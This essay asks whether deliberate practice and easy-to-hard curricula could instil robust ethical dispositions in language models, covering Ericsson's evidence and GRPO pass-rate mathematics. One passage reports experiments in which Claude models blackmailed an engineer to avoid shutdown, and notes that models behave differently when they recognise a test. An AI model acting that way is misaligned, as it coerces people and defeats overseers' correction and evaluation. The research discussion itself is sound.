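# Deliberate practice, curriculum design and the training of robust dispositions

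## The question and the terms it uses

Deliberate practice is practice that a teacher designs to correct a specific weakness, with tasks just beyond the learner's ability, immediate feedback and repetition. The Swedish psychologist Anders Ericsson (1947–2020) held that this kind of practice, more than experience in general, makes people experts. In curriculum learning, a related idea from machine learning, engineers show a model its training examples in a designed order, usually from easy to hard, instead of shuffling them. Both ideas developed around skills like chess, the violin or arithmetic. It is a further question whether they also apply to character, and in particular to the character of an AI system.

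Suppose two copies of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, train on the same thousand ethical cases, each with an answer. The first copy trains on them in order from clear to hard, and the second in random order. In a clear case, a customer asks for help with a fake invoice. A case is hard when duties conflict, when the right act requires a sacrifice, or when the moral feature is easy to miss. For example, a bookkeeping assistant notices that its employer has underpaid a supplier, but pointing this out would ruin the deal it has orders to close. After training, both copies are tested in a situation new to them, in which each runs a company's email account and finds a message it could use to stop the company from replacing it. If the first copy reliably behaves better, the order made the difference, because nothing else differed.

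*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) uses this design for mathematical reasoning, changing only the order of a fixed set of training data. Random order is the standard method, so it is the baseline for any claim about order. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) also tests an anti-curriculum, which starts with the hardest examples. Without that comparison, an easy-to-hard curriculum that beat random order could owe its advantage to sorting by difficulty in either direction. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) traces the appeal of easy-to-hard curricula to human learning, where people master components before they can handle combinations of them.

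### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple, connected processing units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. The model's behaviour isn't written by hand but comes from training, which adjusts the weights when the output differs from its target. The order of the training examples could matter because each adjustment starts from the weights the previous one produced.

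The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has no settled character of its own. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes how a base model can play many characters by predicting what each might say. It can therefore continue a swindler's letter about as easily as an honest clerk's. The later stages, together called post-training, teach it to play one character, the helpful assistant.

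Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. They could include the thousand ethical cases at this stage, each with a written answer.

Preference training comes next in many pipelines. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that it is hard to write a single correct response for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People can, however, say which of two responses is better. In the older method, developers train a separate reward model on these comparisons to score new responses roughly as the human judges would. They then adjust the language model towards high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), now a common method, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

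In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a reward for each attempt, and has its weights adjusted towards the attempts that earned more. The older form of preference training is a case of this, with the reward model as the source of the reward. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer without a human judge. Reinforcement learning can only reshape attempts that a model already makes, as the practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses. The model therefore has no success to build on in tasks it always fails, and little to correct in tasks it always solves. This leaves the edge of ability, the range of tasks that a learner sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which at least suggestively resembles Ericsson's "just beyond present ability".

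Developers already use these stages to shape character as well as competence. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) describe character training as a critical part of industry post-training and say it influences a model's apparent values and ethics as well as its style. They fine-tuned three openly available models into 11 personas, one of them malevolent. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asks for "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" in its constitution for Claude, as quoted in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026).

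### Testing on unfamiliar cases

After a thousand training cases about invoices, testing on one more would show very little, since either copy could pass simply because the new case resembles the old ones. An out-of-distribution test, meaning one whose cases differ in kind from the training cases, would be informative.

In Anthropic's work on blackmail, Claude models were placed in fictional scenarios with a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of a model declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios. The rate of misconduct, averaged over three such scenarios, fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned openly about ethics lowered it to about 3%, and training on a larger set of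 these responses, about 85 million tokens (fragments of words), lowered it to about 1%.

They then changed the kind of case, so that a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model itself has to act. Three million tokens of this advice matched the result of the 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios close to the test and reached a blackmail rate near zero, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. A model can therefore score well on near copies of its training cases and still have the underlying problem. These experiments varied the content of the cases and the quality of the answers but not the order, so they are no evidence about the two copies. They do show that the two copies should be tested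 on situations far from their training.

It is hard to be sure that any test is new to a model that has read much of the internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on stories with no typing errors and then adding some. "Generalizes" also may not refer to a single thing. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested models on several out-of-distribution test sets throughout fine-tuning. After they controlled for performance on familiar data, success on one set sometimes went with success on another and sometimes with failure, depending on the model. The two copies would therefore need a range of unfamiliar tests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses one such test, a set of moral dilemmas with scenarios and values that its training never targeted.

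### Disposition, and what makes one robust

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, which is different from the ability to act that way. Philosophers' standard example is a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* adds the example of an irascible man, who would become angry if provoked. Both examples suggest a simple analysis: a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred.

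Lewis rejects the analysis, and philosophers' reasons for doubting it bear directly on testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard counterexamples. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material will survive a blow, though many would say that it is as fragile as ever; the packing masks the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it mimics fragility if someone who hates the squeak of styrofoam tears it apart whenever it is struck. Both can happen with language models. A filter that blocks harmful output masks a bad disposition in the model behind it. A model that behaves well only when the situation looks like a test mimics a good disposition, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Good conduct under test is therefore evidence of a good disposition,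 but it can mislead.

The difference from ability has a mathematical form. In the standard model of test performance, the chance of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that tendencies, which they call propensities, work differently, because too much can be as bad as too little. They multiply two such curves,

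P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ now stands for the strength of the tendency, l and u for the lower and upper limits of the range that the situation calls for, and A rescales the peak to 1. The result is a hill. One of their examples is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a 50% chance and 500 dollars with a 1% chance. On average these are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A reckless chooser takes the last and a timid one the first, and both can be perfectly good at the arithmetic. Tendencies that the researchers estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and tendency and ability together predicted better than either alone.

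Honesty seems to have this shape too, since an honest person neither lies nor blurts out every truth regardless of tact. But it also involves more than a single scale can capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a deeply entrenched disposition that covers what a person notices, values and feels as well as what she does. It calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue on the strength of a single act, or even a series of similar acts. By that standard, honest conduct in a thousand invoice cases would not be enough to establish the virtue of honesty.

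A disposition is robust when it holds in unfamiliar situations, under pressure and after further training. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets a similar standard for AI systems, that their value-sensitive dispositions should stay stable under perturbation, distribution shift and changing incentives. A model could meet one of these conditions and fail another. *EigenBench* (2025) gives a rough measure of how much context matters. It scored five models on their values, each under five instructed personas, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate". The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%, so something in the model persists across prompts, but the instructions affected the scores much more.

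The evidence on whether dispositions survive further training is mixed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that models that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning stayed better aligned than the others throughout, but this was a mild test because the reinforcement learning itself aimed at harmlessness. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews attempts to instil values between pretraining and post-training, and finds that the effects of some survive later stages, while others weaken when the model has to resist active pressure.

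The skill model of virtue connects Ericsson's research on violinists to the training of character. On this model, people acquire good character as they acquire a skill, by practice. The idea is ancient, and Stichter (2007) credits the philosopher Julia Annas with reviving it. On her view, acting well has the same intellectual structure as working well at a craft. In *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, Stichter explicitly connects the model with deliberate practice. He argues that repeating what one can already do brings little improvement, and that the learner needs specific goals, feedback, and attempts at what he cannot yet do. If virtue is like this, a person could train honesty roughly as a pianist trains a weak left hand. Critics object that a person can have a skill without caring to use it, but cannot be honest without caring to be honest.

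### The argument

The case for expecting the ordered copy to do better has five premises.

1. Deliberate practice builds reliable skill.
2. Its parts have working counterparts in machine training.
3. People can grade ethical cases by difficulty and mark the answers reliably.
4. The order of training leaves a lasting mark on the model.
5. Training of this kind builds a disposition and not only a competence.

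Therefore hard ethical cases in a designed order should produce dispositions that generalize better than the same cases in random order.

Someone who accepts only the first three premises has a reason to train models on hard ethical cases with good feedback, but no reason to care about the order of the cases. The fourth premise supplies that reason. It is a demanding claim, because later training keeps changing the same weights and could erase the effect of the order. Ethics differs from chess on the third premise, because somebody has to decide which answer to the bookkeeper's case is right, while the result of a chess game is clear from the board. Without the fifth premise, the ordered copy might only be better at answering ethics questions.

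The conclusion could also be true even if the argument for it fails. An ordered curriculum might help for some reason that applies to neural networks but not to people. So a well-run direct comparison of the two copies would be stronger evidence than any number of studies of violinists.

The table sets out the pairings that the second premise relies on. They are proposals about which part answers to which.

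| Part of deliberate practice | Proposed counterpart in machine training |
|---|---|
| A teacher aims practice at a specific weakness | Adversarial training: developers search out inputs on which the current model fails, and train on them |
| Tasks lie just beyond present ability | Selection of tasks that the model solves only some of the time; self-play, in which the opponent is the model itself or a copy, so that the tasks grow harder as it improves |
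| A new goal follows once the learner reaches the last | Curriculum learning |
| Feedback is immediate | The error on an example answer, the mark on a preferred answer, or a reward |
| The learner repeats the task | Many adjustments of the weights on the same or similar examples |

AlphaZero is the best-known product of self-play. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it can teach itself three games to a very high standard. The table has no row for motivation, which Stichter counts among the most important factors in whether someone becomes an expert. A student must want to keep practising, but a training run does not depend on the model having any motivation.

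## Deliberate practice in Ericsson's sense and the evidence for it

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, drew several conditions for effective practice from earlier research on learning. The first is that the learner is motivated to attend to the task and make an effort to improve. The task also has to suit what the learner already knows, so that a short explanation is enough to understand it, and the learner needs immediate feedback and repetition. Ericsson and colleagues added a teacher to these conditions, who diagnoses the student's errors, sets exercises for the weak parts, orders them and decides when the student is ready for something harder. They used the term "deliberate practice" for the exercises the student does alone between lessons.

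The idea therefore included a designed order of practice from the start, though a teacher set that order by continually judging what one student needed, not by following a fixed list. Researchers studying deliberate practice have hardly tested this part of the idea, since they have mostly counted hours.

### Experience, purposeful practice and the 10,000-hour rule

Ericsson and colleagues use baseball to show how deliberate practice differs from experience. In a three-hour game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, of which perhaps one or two test a particular weakness. With a pitcher who throws only for him, he gets several hundred chances to work on that weakness in the same time. Paid work also limits practice because mistakes are costly, so people stick to methods they already trust. In one old study, typesetters with about ten years in the trade were evidently working well below their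 potential, since they improved their output by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks once their employer offered a bonus.

The 1993 paper had no name for the serious practice that many people do without a teacher. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, admit that this caused confusion. They reserve "deliberate practice" for individual training under a qualified teacher in a field with well-tested methods. A chess player who analyses positions alone from books to improve is doing purposeful practice. Someone playing a friendly game of tennis is doing naive practice, which means simply taking part.

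The 10,000-hour rule leaves out all of this. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made it famous in his book *Outliers* (2008), where he called ten thousand hours the "magic number" for expertise. The number is close to an average from the 1993 study, whose best violinists had passed 10,000 hours by age 20. But an average isn't a threshold, and Ericsson and Harwell think about 25,000 hours would be more accurate for winners of international piano competitions. Gladwell also counts public performances and paid work in his examples. Ericsson contributed to the confusion, though. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) quote a 2007 magazine article in which he and his co-authors wrote that even the most gifted performers need at least ten years, or 10,000 hours, of intense training before they win international competitions.

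### What practice is supposed to build

Ericsson explained the effect of good practice through mental representations, the models of a task that a performer holds in mind. Ericsson and Harwell describe three that a musician needs: one for imagining how a passage should sound, one for turning that goal into a controlled attempt on the instrument, and one for hearing what she actually played. The third lets her compare the result with the goal and correct the difference in her next attempt. The teacher's job includes improving this third representation until the student notices faults she used to miss.

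Without such representations, hours of practice can achieve very little. Researchers filmed children aged 7 to 9 practising music alone and found that they didn't recognise their mistakes and played the piece through a few times with essentially no improvement. In Ericsson's early memory research with Bill Chase, one college student raised the number of random digits he could repeat from 7 to 79, in more than 200 hours of training, after he found ways to code the digits using things he already knew. Another student kept rehearsing the digits and barely improved.

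On Ericsson's account, people usually try to make everyday skills such as driving automatic within weeks or months, so that the skills take less effort. An expert resists this and keeps refining her mental representations, because they let her control and change her performance.

### The violinists of Berlin and Cleveland

The main evidence in the 1993 paper comes from violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors nominated students who might become international soloists, and ten of these formed the "best" group. Ten "good" violinists came from the same department, and a third group of ten came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. The researchers matched the groups for age and sex. The students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin, and kept a diary for a week.

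On these estimates, the best group had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours by age 18, the good group for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged professionals from two leading Berlin orchestras gave estimates averaging 7,336 hours, almost the same as the best students. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that the groups' skill corresponded completely to their accumulated practice.

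A study like this can't show that the practice caused the skill, because nobody assigned the students to practise more or less. A child who learns quickly gets more praise and better teachers, and so has more reason to continue. The psychologist Robert Sternberg suggested that practice may be partly a stand-in for ability, since people give up what they do badly. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their studies to test whether the most talented students practise more. The sample also leaves out everyone who practised hard but never got into the academy.

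The study also relied on students' memories of how much they had practised. Their estimates for a current typical week were about 5 hours higher than the totals in their diaries, although students who gave higher estimates also tended to record more practice (a correlation of 0.74). Nobody could check the childhood estimates this way. A student who knew he was in the "best" group and knew what the researchers expected might well have remembered more practice than he had done.

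Macnamara and Maitra repeated the study in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019), with safeguards against this. They recruited 13 violinists for each group, the top two groups from the Cleveland Institute of Music and the third from a neighbouring university department. The interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know that there were groups. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses before looking at the data.

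The less accomplished players had again practised much less, about 4,558 hours by the age of 18. But the best violinists averaged 8,224 hours and the good ones 9,844, a difference that was not statistically significant and was the opposite of what Ericsson's theory predicts. Practice alone explained 26% of the variance in skill between the groups, compared with the 48% that Macnamara and Maitra calculate for the Berlin study.

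The replication also has weaknesses. Its sample of 39 violinists is still small, and the top two groups may have been closer in skill than those in Berlin. Their average numbers of successful competition entries, 13.3 and 8.7, did not differ significantly, while the Berlin averages of 2.9 and 0.6 did. If the professors' "best" and "good" students in Cleveland were nearly equal in skill, we would expect them to have practised for a similar number of hours. Both studies still support the more modest finding that serious violin students have practised far more than less serious ones.

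### How much practice explains

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies of practice across many fields, with 11,135 participants in total. The average correlation r between accumulated practice and performance was 0.35. The square of r gives the share of the variance in performance that is associated with differences in practice, which was 12%. The result depended heavily on the field.

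| Field | Average correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.51 | 26% |
| Music | 0.46 | 21% |
| Sports | 0.42 | 18% |
| Education | 0.21 | 4% |
| Professions | 0.05 | less than 1% |

The same authors published a *Corrigendum* (2018) to this paper, and articles from 2019 give slightly higher figures, 14% overall and 23% for music. The professions row is based on only seven results from 321 people, so it is weak evidence that practice has no effect in professional work.

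Two of their other comparisons matter more for character. Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, and 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency. Moral life seems closer to the unpredictable activities. Practice also explained 20% of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past, 12% when they used questionnaires, and only 5% when they relied on logs kept at the time. The studies differed in other ways, but this is the pattern one would see if successful people exaggerated their past practice.

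Ericsson replied that much of this was not deliberate practice. Ericsson (2016) objected that a later meta-analysis of sports left out two estimates of individual training with a coach, whose correlations with performance were 0.87 and 0.92. Ericsson and Harwell then reviewed each result in the 2014 collection. One study of nurses had counted hours at lectures and seminars. Another result was based on the total hours of all the activities athletes reported, including watching their sport on television. State-level athletes in that study watched nearly twice as much as international athletes, while the international athletes had eight times as many hours of individual coaching. The combined total therefore hid the difference between coaching and other activities that Ericsson cared about.

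Ericsson and Harwell kept only the results that met three criteria. The performance had to be reproducibly superior, the practice had to aim at that performance, and it had to be solitary or individually supervised. Fourteen results remained, with an average correlation of 0.54, so that practice explained 29% of the variance. They then corrected for errors of measurement, which weaken any correlation. The correction divides the explained variance by the reliability of each measure, where 1 would mean no random error. Taking 0.6 for the practice estimates and 0.8 for performance, they got

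0.54² / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61,

or 61%.

The result of this last step depends heavily on how reliable the practice estimates are assumed to be. Hambrick and colleagues point out that a 2007 paper that Ericsson co-wrote put the reliability of such estimates at 0.8 or above. With 0.8 instead of 0.6, the formula gives about 46%. The correction also accounts only for random error. If good performers systematically exaggerate their practice, the true figure could be lower than the uncorrected one.

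Ericsson and Harwell's reply is largely right about which studies to exclude. Studies of lectures and television don't test a theory about individual exercises with feedback, and removing them roughly doubled the estimated effect. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* supports the exclusions because many of the pooled measures did not assess individualized practice. But Ericsson and Harwell chose their criteria after the results were known, and they were defending Ericsson's own theory.

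The reply is much weaker on the role of the teacher. In the 14 results, practice with a teacher's guidance had a correlation of 0.56 with performance and practice without one had 0.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Macnamara and Maitra had asked their violinists separately about teacher-designed exercises. These explained 23% of the variance, slightly less than practice alone, and the violinists rated them as less relevant to improvement. Hambrick and colleagues also show that Ericsson's definition moved back and forth. In 1998 and 2007 he allowed performers to design their own deliberate practice, but in 2015 and 2020 he required a teacher. The Berlin study, the most famous study of deliberate practice, measured only "practice alone" and did not ask who designed it, so it did not measure deliberate practice if the strict definition is right.

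The first premise of the argument about ethical training, that deliberate practice builds reliable skill, is therefore better supported than the dispute might suggest. Hambrick and colleagues distinguish whether training improves a given person from whether differences in training explain why some people are better than others. They accept that training improves people, sometimes enormously, as with the student who learned to repeat 79 digits. The percentages of variance all concern the second question. The premise requires only that training improves people, plus some evidence that deliberate practice works better than the alternatives. To get that evidence, researchers have to assign people to different kinds of training.

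### Controlled evidence from medicine

The best evidence of this kind comes from medical education. Trainee doctors traditionally learn procedures on the ward, from whatever patients come in. In simulation-based training, they practise on mannequins or computer models while an instructor watches and corrects them. Many of these programmes use mastery learning, in which every trainee continues until reaching a fixed standard, however long it takes.

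McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues (2011) pooled 14 studies that compared simulation training with deliberate practice against traditional clinical education. The skills included keyhole surgery, advanced life support and catheter insertion. The overall effect was very large, with a correlation of 0.71 between type of training and performance (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.76). This figure isn't comparable with the percentages from the violin studies, because researchers in the pooled studies set up the contrast in training themselves, and a bigger contrast produces a bigger correlation.

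Deliberate practice by doctors can benefit their patients. Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues (2009) trained junior doctors on a simulator to insert central venous catheters, tubes that run into a large vein. In the intensive care unit where these doctors worked, bloodstream infections fell from 3.20 to 0.50 per 1,000 catheter-days. Another unit in the same hospital had a rate of 5.03 over the study period. The researchers did not assign doctors to the two units at random, so other changes in the unit could have contributed, but the size of the fall still suggests that the training helped.

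These studies come much closer than the study of violinists to showing that deliberate practice causes skill. However, they compare a whole package with ordinary training. The simulator group often got more attempts, more feedback and a standard it had to meet, so we can't tell from the results which of these caused the improvement. The older research on tutoring that Ericsson and colleagues cite has the same limitation. When researchers randomly assigned students to a tutor or to conventional teaching, the average tutored student did as well as the top 2% of the others, an effect far larger than later studies of tutoring have usually found. But a tutor corrects errors, adjusts the difficulty and chooses the order, all at once. Separate experiments on blocked and mixed practice vary only the order.

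In the medical procedures, an instructor can also see at once whether the needle is in the right place, which is a kind of check that ethical cases often don't allow.

### How far practised skill carries

The catheter result is a case of transfer, since the doctors learned on a mannequin and then performed the same procedure on patients. Skill transfers much less well to tasks that differ in kind from the practised ones.

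To find out whether experts' skills are specific to their field, researchers usually test them both inside and outside it (Charness, 2021). In the classic example, from 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed chess players structured and random positions and asked them to recall each one. Ericsson and colleagues, reviewing research of this type, report that experts remember typical material from their own field far better than other people do, but that this advantage disappears when the material is shuffled or comes from another field. Experts' speed is also specific to their field and does not show up in general tests of reaction time. When Ericsson and Chase switched their own trainee from digits to letters, his memory span fell back to about six.

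Even within music, practising one skill may not improve a related one. Ericsson and Harwell discuss a study of 16 pianists who had to play unfamiliar music at sight. Hours of deliberate practice towards becoming a soloist had a correlation of 0.32 with sight-reading, which was not statistically significant, while hours spent accompanying other musicians had a correlation of 0.63. The sample is too small to rule out a real effect of solo practice, but sight-reading seems to depend at least partly on extensive experience of similar playing.

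Ericsson and Harwell use this result to defend their theory. They exclude sight-reading tests from their reanalysis because soloists don't train for sight-reading, and they cite a large body of evidence that the effects of training are specific. That is a fair reason to exclude the tests, but it makes their defence of deliberate practice depend on its effects being narrow. Anyone who cites Ericsson's findings to support training character has to accept that the effects are narrow as well as large.

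Maintaining a skill also takes continued practice. In one study, older professional pianists had accumulated about 57,700 hours of solitary practice, compared with 17,900 for young experts, but performed no better on the test tasks. The older pianists' practice over the last ten years predicted their performance better than their lifetime total did. Musicians who stop for several years need long retraining before they can play at a high level again.

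Premise 1 is therefore well supported for skill at the practised task and closely related tasks, as long as practice continues. A robust disposition must also hold in situations the learner never practised. How serious this gap is depends on which ethical tasks are closely related. Perhaps noticing a dishonest invoice and noticing a dishonest argument draw on the same representation of honesty. If they are instead as separate as memory for digits and memory for letters, a learner could master many invoice cases without becoming more honest in other situations.

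## How to find tasks at the edge of ability

A violin teacher can hear when an exercise is too hard for a student, but people training language models usually measure difficulty by the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed. Many researchers now select tasks with a middling pass rate for reinforcement learning, mainly for mathematical reasons.

### Eight attempts at one case

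Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for training models on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a checker marks each attempt 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

score = (R − m) / s

Here R is the attempt's reward, m is the group's average reward, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

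Suppose the bookkeeping assistant attempts the case of the underpaid supplier eight times, and an attempt counts as right if it points out the underpayment. If four attempts are right, m and s are both 1/2, so each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, m is 1/8 and s is about 0.33, so the right answer scores much higher for being rare, about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones scores about −0.38.

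If all eight attempts miss the underpayment, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight get it right. A developer who saw eight failures would learn that the model has a serious blind spot, but the training method can't use that information because it only compares attempts with each other.

A model can also fail eight times through bad luck. If its true pass rate is 5%, the chance of eight failures is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, so about two groups in three contain no success and give no signal. In general, if p is the true pass rate and G the number of attempts, a group gives no signal with probability

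p^G + (1 − p)^G.

At a pass rate of 1/2, the chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is less than 1%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula for this chance to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems. With eight attempts per problem, 44% of the groups of attempts would have taught the model nothing, because every attempt in the group would have had the same result.

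### The variance of the reward

The usefulness of a task therefore depends on how much the rewards vary, and the variance has a simple formula. The reward is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average is p. The variance is the average squared distance from that average:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p).

If a model solves a task with probability p, the variance of its pass/fail result is p(1 − p). This is zero for a task that the model always fails or always solves. It peaks at 1/4 when p is 1/2, and falls to about 0.11 when p is 1/8 and about 0.05 when p is 5%.

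Bay and Yearick prove that a GRPO update is the product of a direction, away from the group's wrong attempts and towards its right ones, and a multiplier s, the standard deviation within the group. Four successes in eight give a multiplier of 0.5, and one success gives 0.33. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by s when it scores the attempts, so its multiplier is s², which is 0.25 for four successes and 0.11 for one. A group with one success therefore gets about two-thirds of the maximum multiplier under GRPO, but less than half under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Both methods give the most weight to prompts the model solves about half the time, and designers can choose how strong that preference is.

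*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) derives p(1 − p) in a different way. It proves that the distance between the current model and the best model that this kind of training could produce from it is at least proportional to p(1 − p). For a task that the model never solves, this distance is zero, because reinforcement learning can only change the likelihood of attempts that the model already makes.

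### Filtering problems by pass rate

The simplest remedy is to discard problems that give no training signal. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system that has the model attempt more problems than each update needs, then drops those with a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1. With this filtering, training reached the same performance faster.

The discarded attempts still cost computing time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the average number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure:

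1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1.

That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 1/2, about 20 at 5% and about 100 at 1%. According to the paper, published results usually count only the steps in which the model learns, and the number of sampling steps may be five times as high.

Bae and colleagues filter more strictly. Their model attempts each problem 16 times, and they train only on problems whose pass rate falls within a chosen band, such as 20% to 80%. They measure the pass rate during training, so the selection changes as the model improves. They report average gains across five mathematics tests of 4.2 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 4.5 points for one with 7 billion, with less than half as many updates as plain GRPO. Their largest gains on single tests are less reliable. The smaller model gained 10 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, but scores there move in steps of about 3.3 points,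 as they would on a test of 30 problems, so the gain is probably three more correct answers.

In their experiments with the smaller model, some runs used problems filtered by difficulty in advance, and others also arranged the filtered problems in order of difficulty. When a larger model rated the difficulty, the average score was 28.4 with filtering alone and 27.8 with ordering as well. When the model's own starting version rated it, the scores were 26.3 and 26.7. Plain GRPO scored 26.3. The differences between the filtered and ordered runs are too small and inconsistent to show that order helped or hurt, but filtering seems to have helped at least when the larger model rated the difficulty.

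*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that when every problem gets the same number of attempts, a filter will mostly discard the difficult ones, and training concentrates on a narrow middle band. Its method gives harder problems more attempts. Bay and Yearick's calculations support this approach. At a pass rate of 50%, 11 attempts capture 95% of the signal that a very large group of attempts would give, but at a pass rate of 5%, it takes 69.

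*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) identifies a second problem with discarding silent groups. A right answer to a hard problem nearly always belongs to a mixed group, so discarding the silent groups hardly changes its average score. Most wrong answers belong to silent groups, where they score zero, so discarding those groups makes the average penalty for a wrong answer much larger. The model then learns mainly to avoid the wrong answers it has given, and much less to repeat the rare right one. The bookkeeping assistant might stop using one bad excuse for staying quiet without becoming much more likely to speak up.

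Some evidence also favors harder problems over middling ones. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) compares training sets of easy, medium, hard and randomly chosen problems, for a developer who can afford to label only a limited number. The hardest set gave the largest gains with GRPO. The formula p(1 − p) may still hold, because it describes a problem's value only at one moment. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time at the start may pass through the most useful range later, while an easy one soon reaches a pass rate of 1 and stops contributing. If so, developers who must choose all their problems before training should choose harder ones than developers who can keep choosing during training.

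The newest methods can also create problems during training. In *Frontier Learning* (2026), a program generates puzzles and problems with adjustable features, and the training system stores the settings that currently suit the model. It changes these settings at random to find new ones, without being told in advance which features make a problem harder. On one of the five tasks, this approach scored 71.8, against 33.3 for the methods it was compared with, and it kept improving after they had levelled off. This kind of generator needs a program that can check every new answer, and nobody has one for ethical cases.

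### Learnability, uncertainty and the 85% rule

Outside language models, researchers call p(1 − p) the learnability of a task. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gives an intuitive reason why this product roughly measures expected improvement. The pass rate p is the chance that an attempt gives the learner a success to build on, and 1 − p is how much room the learner has to improve.

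A method called Sampling for Learnability uses this measure to choose training mazes for simulated robots and other agents learning to navigate. In its standard form, the agent tries 5,000 random mazes, and the system stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of each training batch comes from this store and half from new random mazes. Then the agent tries another 5,000. In tests, this worked better than choosing mazes by the usual estimates of regret, the gap between the return a policy earns and the best return possible.

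Averaged over all random mazes, the methods did about equally well with a single robot, but the agents trained on learnable mazes did better on the mazes where each agent was weakest. This is encouraging, because the worst cases matter more than the average for a disposition that should hold under pressure. The worst mazes were still random mazes of the kind the agents had trained on, though, so this test measured robustness only within a familiar type of task.

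Rutherford and colleagues apply the measure only to tasks that the agent clearly passes or fails and whose outcome doesn't depend on chance. A middling pass rate shows that a task is at the edge of ability only if the marks are reliable. If two judges disagree about the right answer to an ethical case, the marks are partly noise, and the model can have a pass rate near 1/2 however well it understands the case, which would make the case look ideal for training.

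A related measure, prediction entropy, doesn't require marks at all. It measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers:

H = −Σ f(y) log f(y),

where f(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. Entropy is zero when the model puts everything on one answer, and highest when it finds all answers equally likely. It works well for finding cases where the model hesitates. But a model that is confidently wrong has low entropy, and so looks the same as one that is confidently right. This matters for ethical cases in which the moral feature is easy to miss. An assistant that has overlooked the underpayment has no reason to hesitate, so entropy would not pick out the case. The pass rate would at least reveal the failure, though GRPO could do nothing with it until the model had succeeded once.

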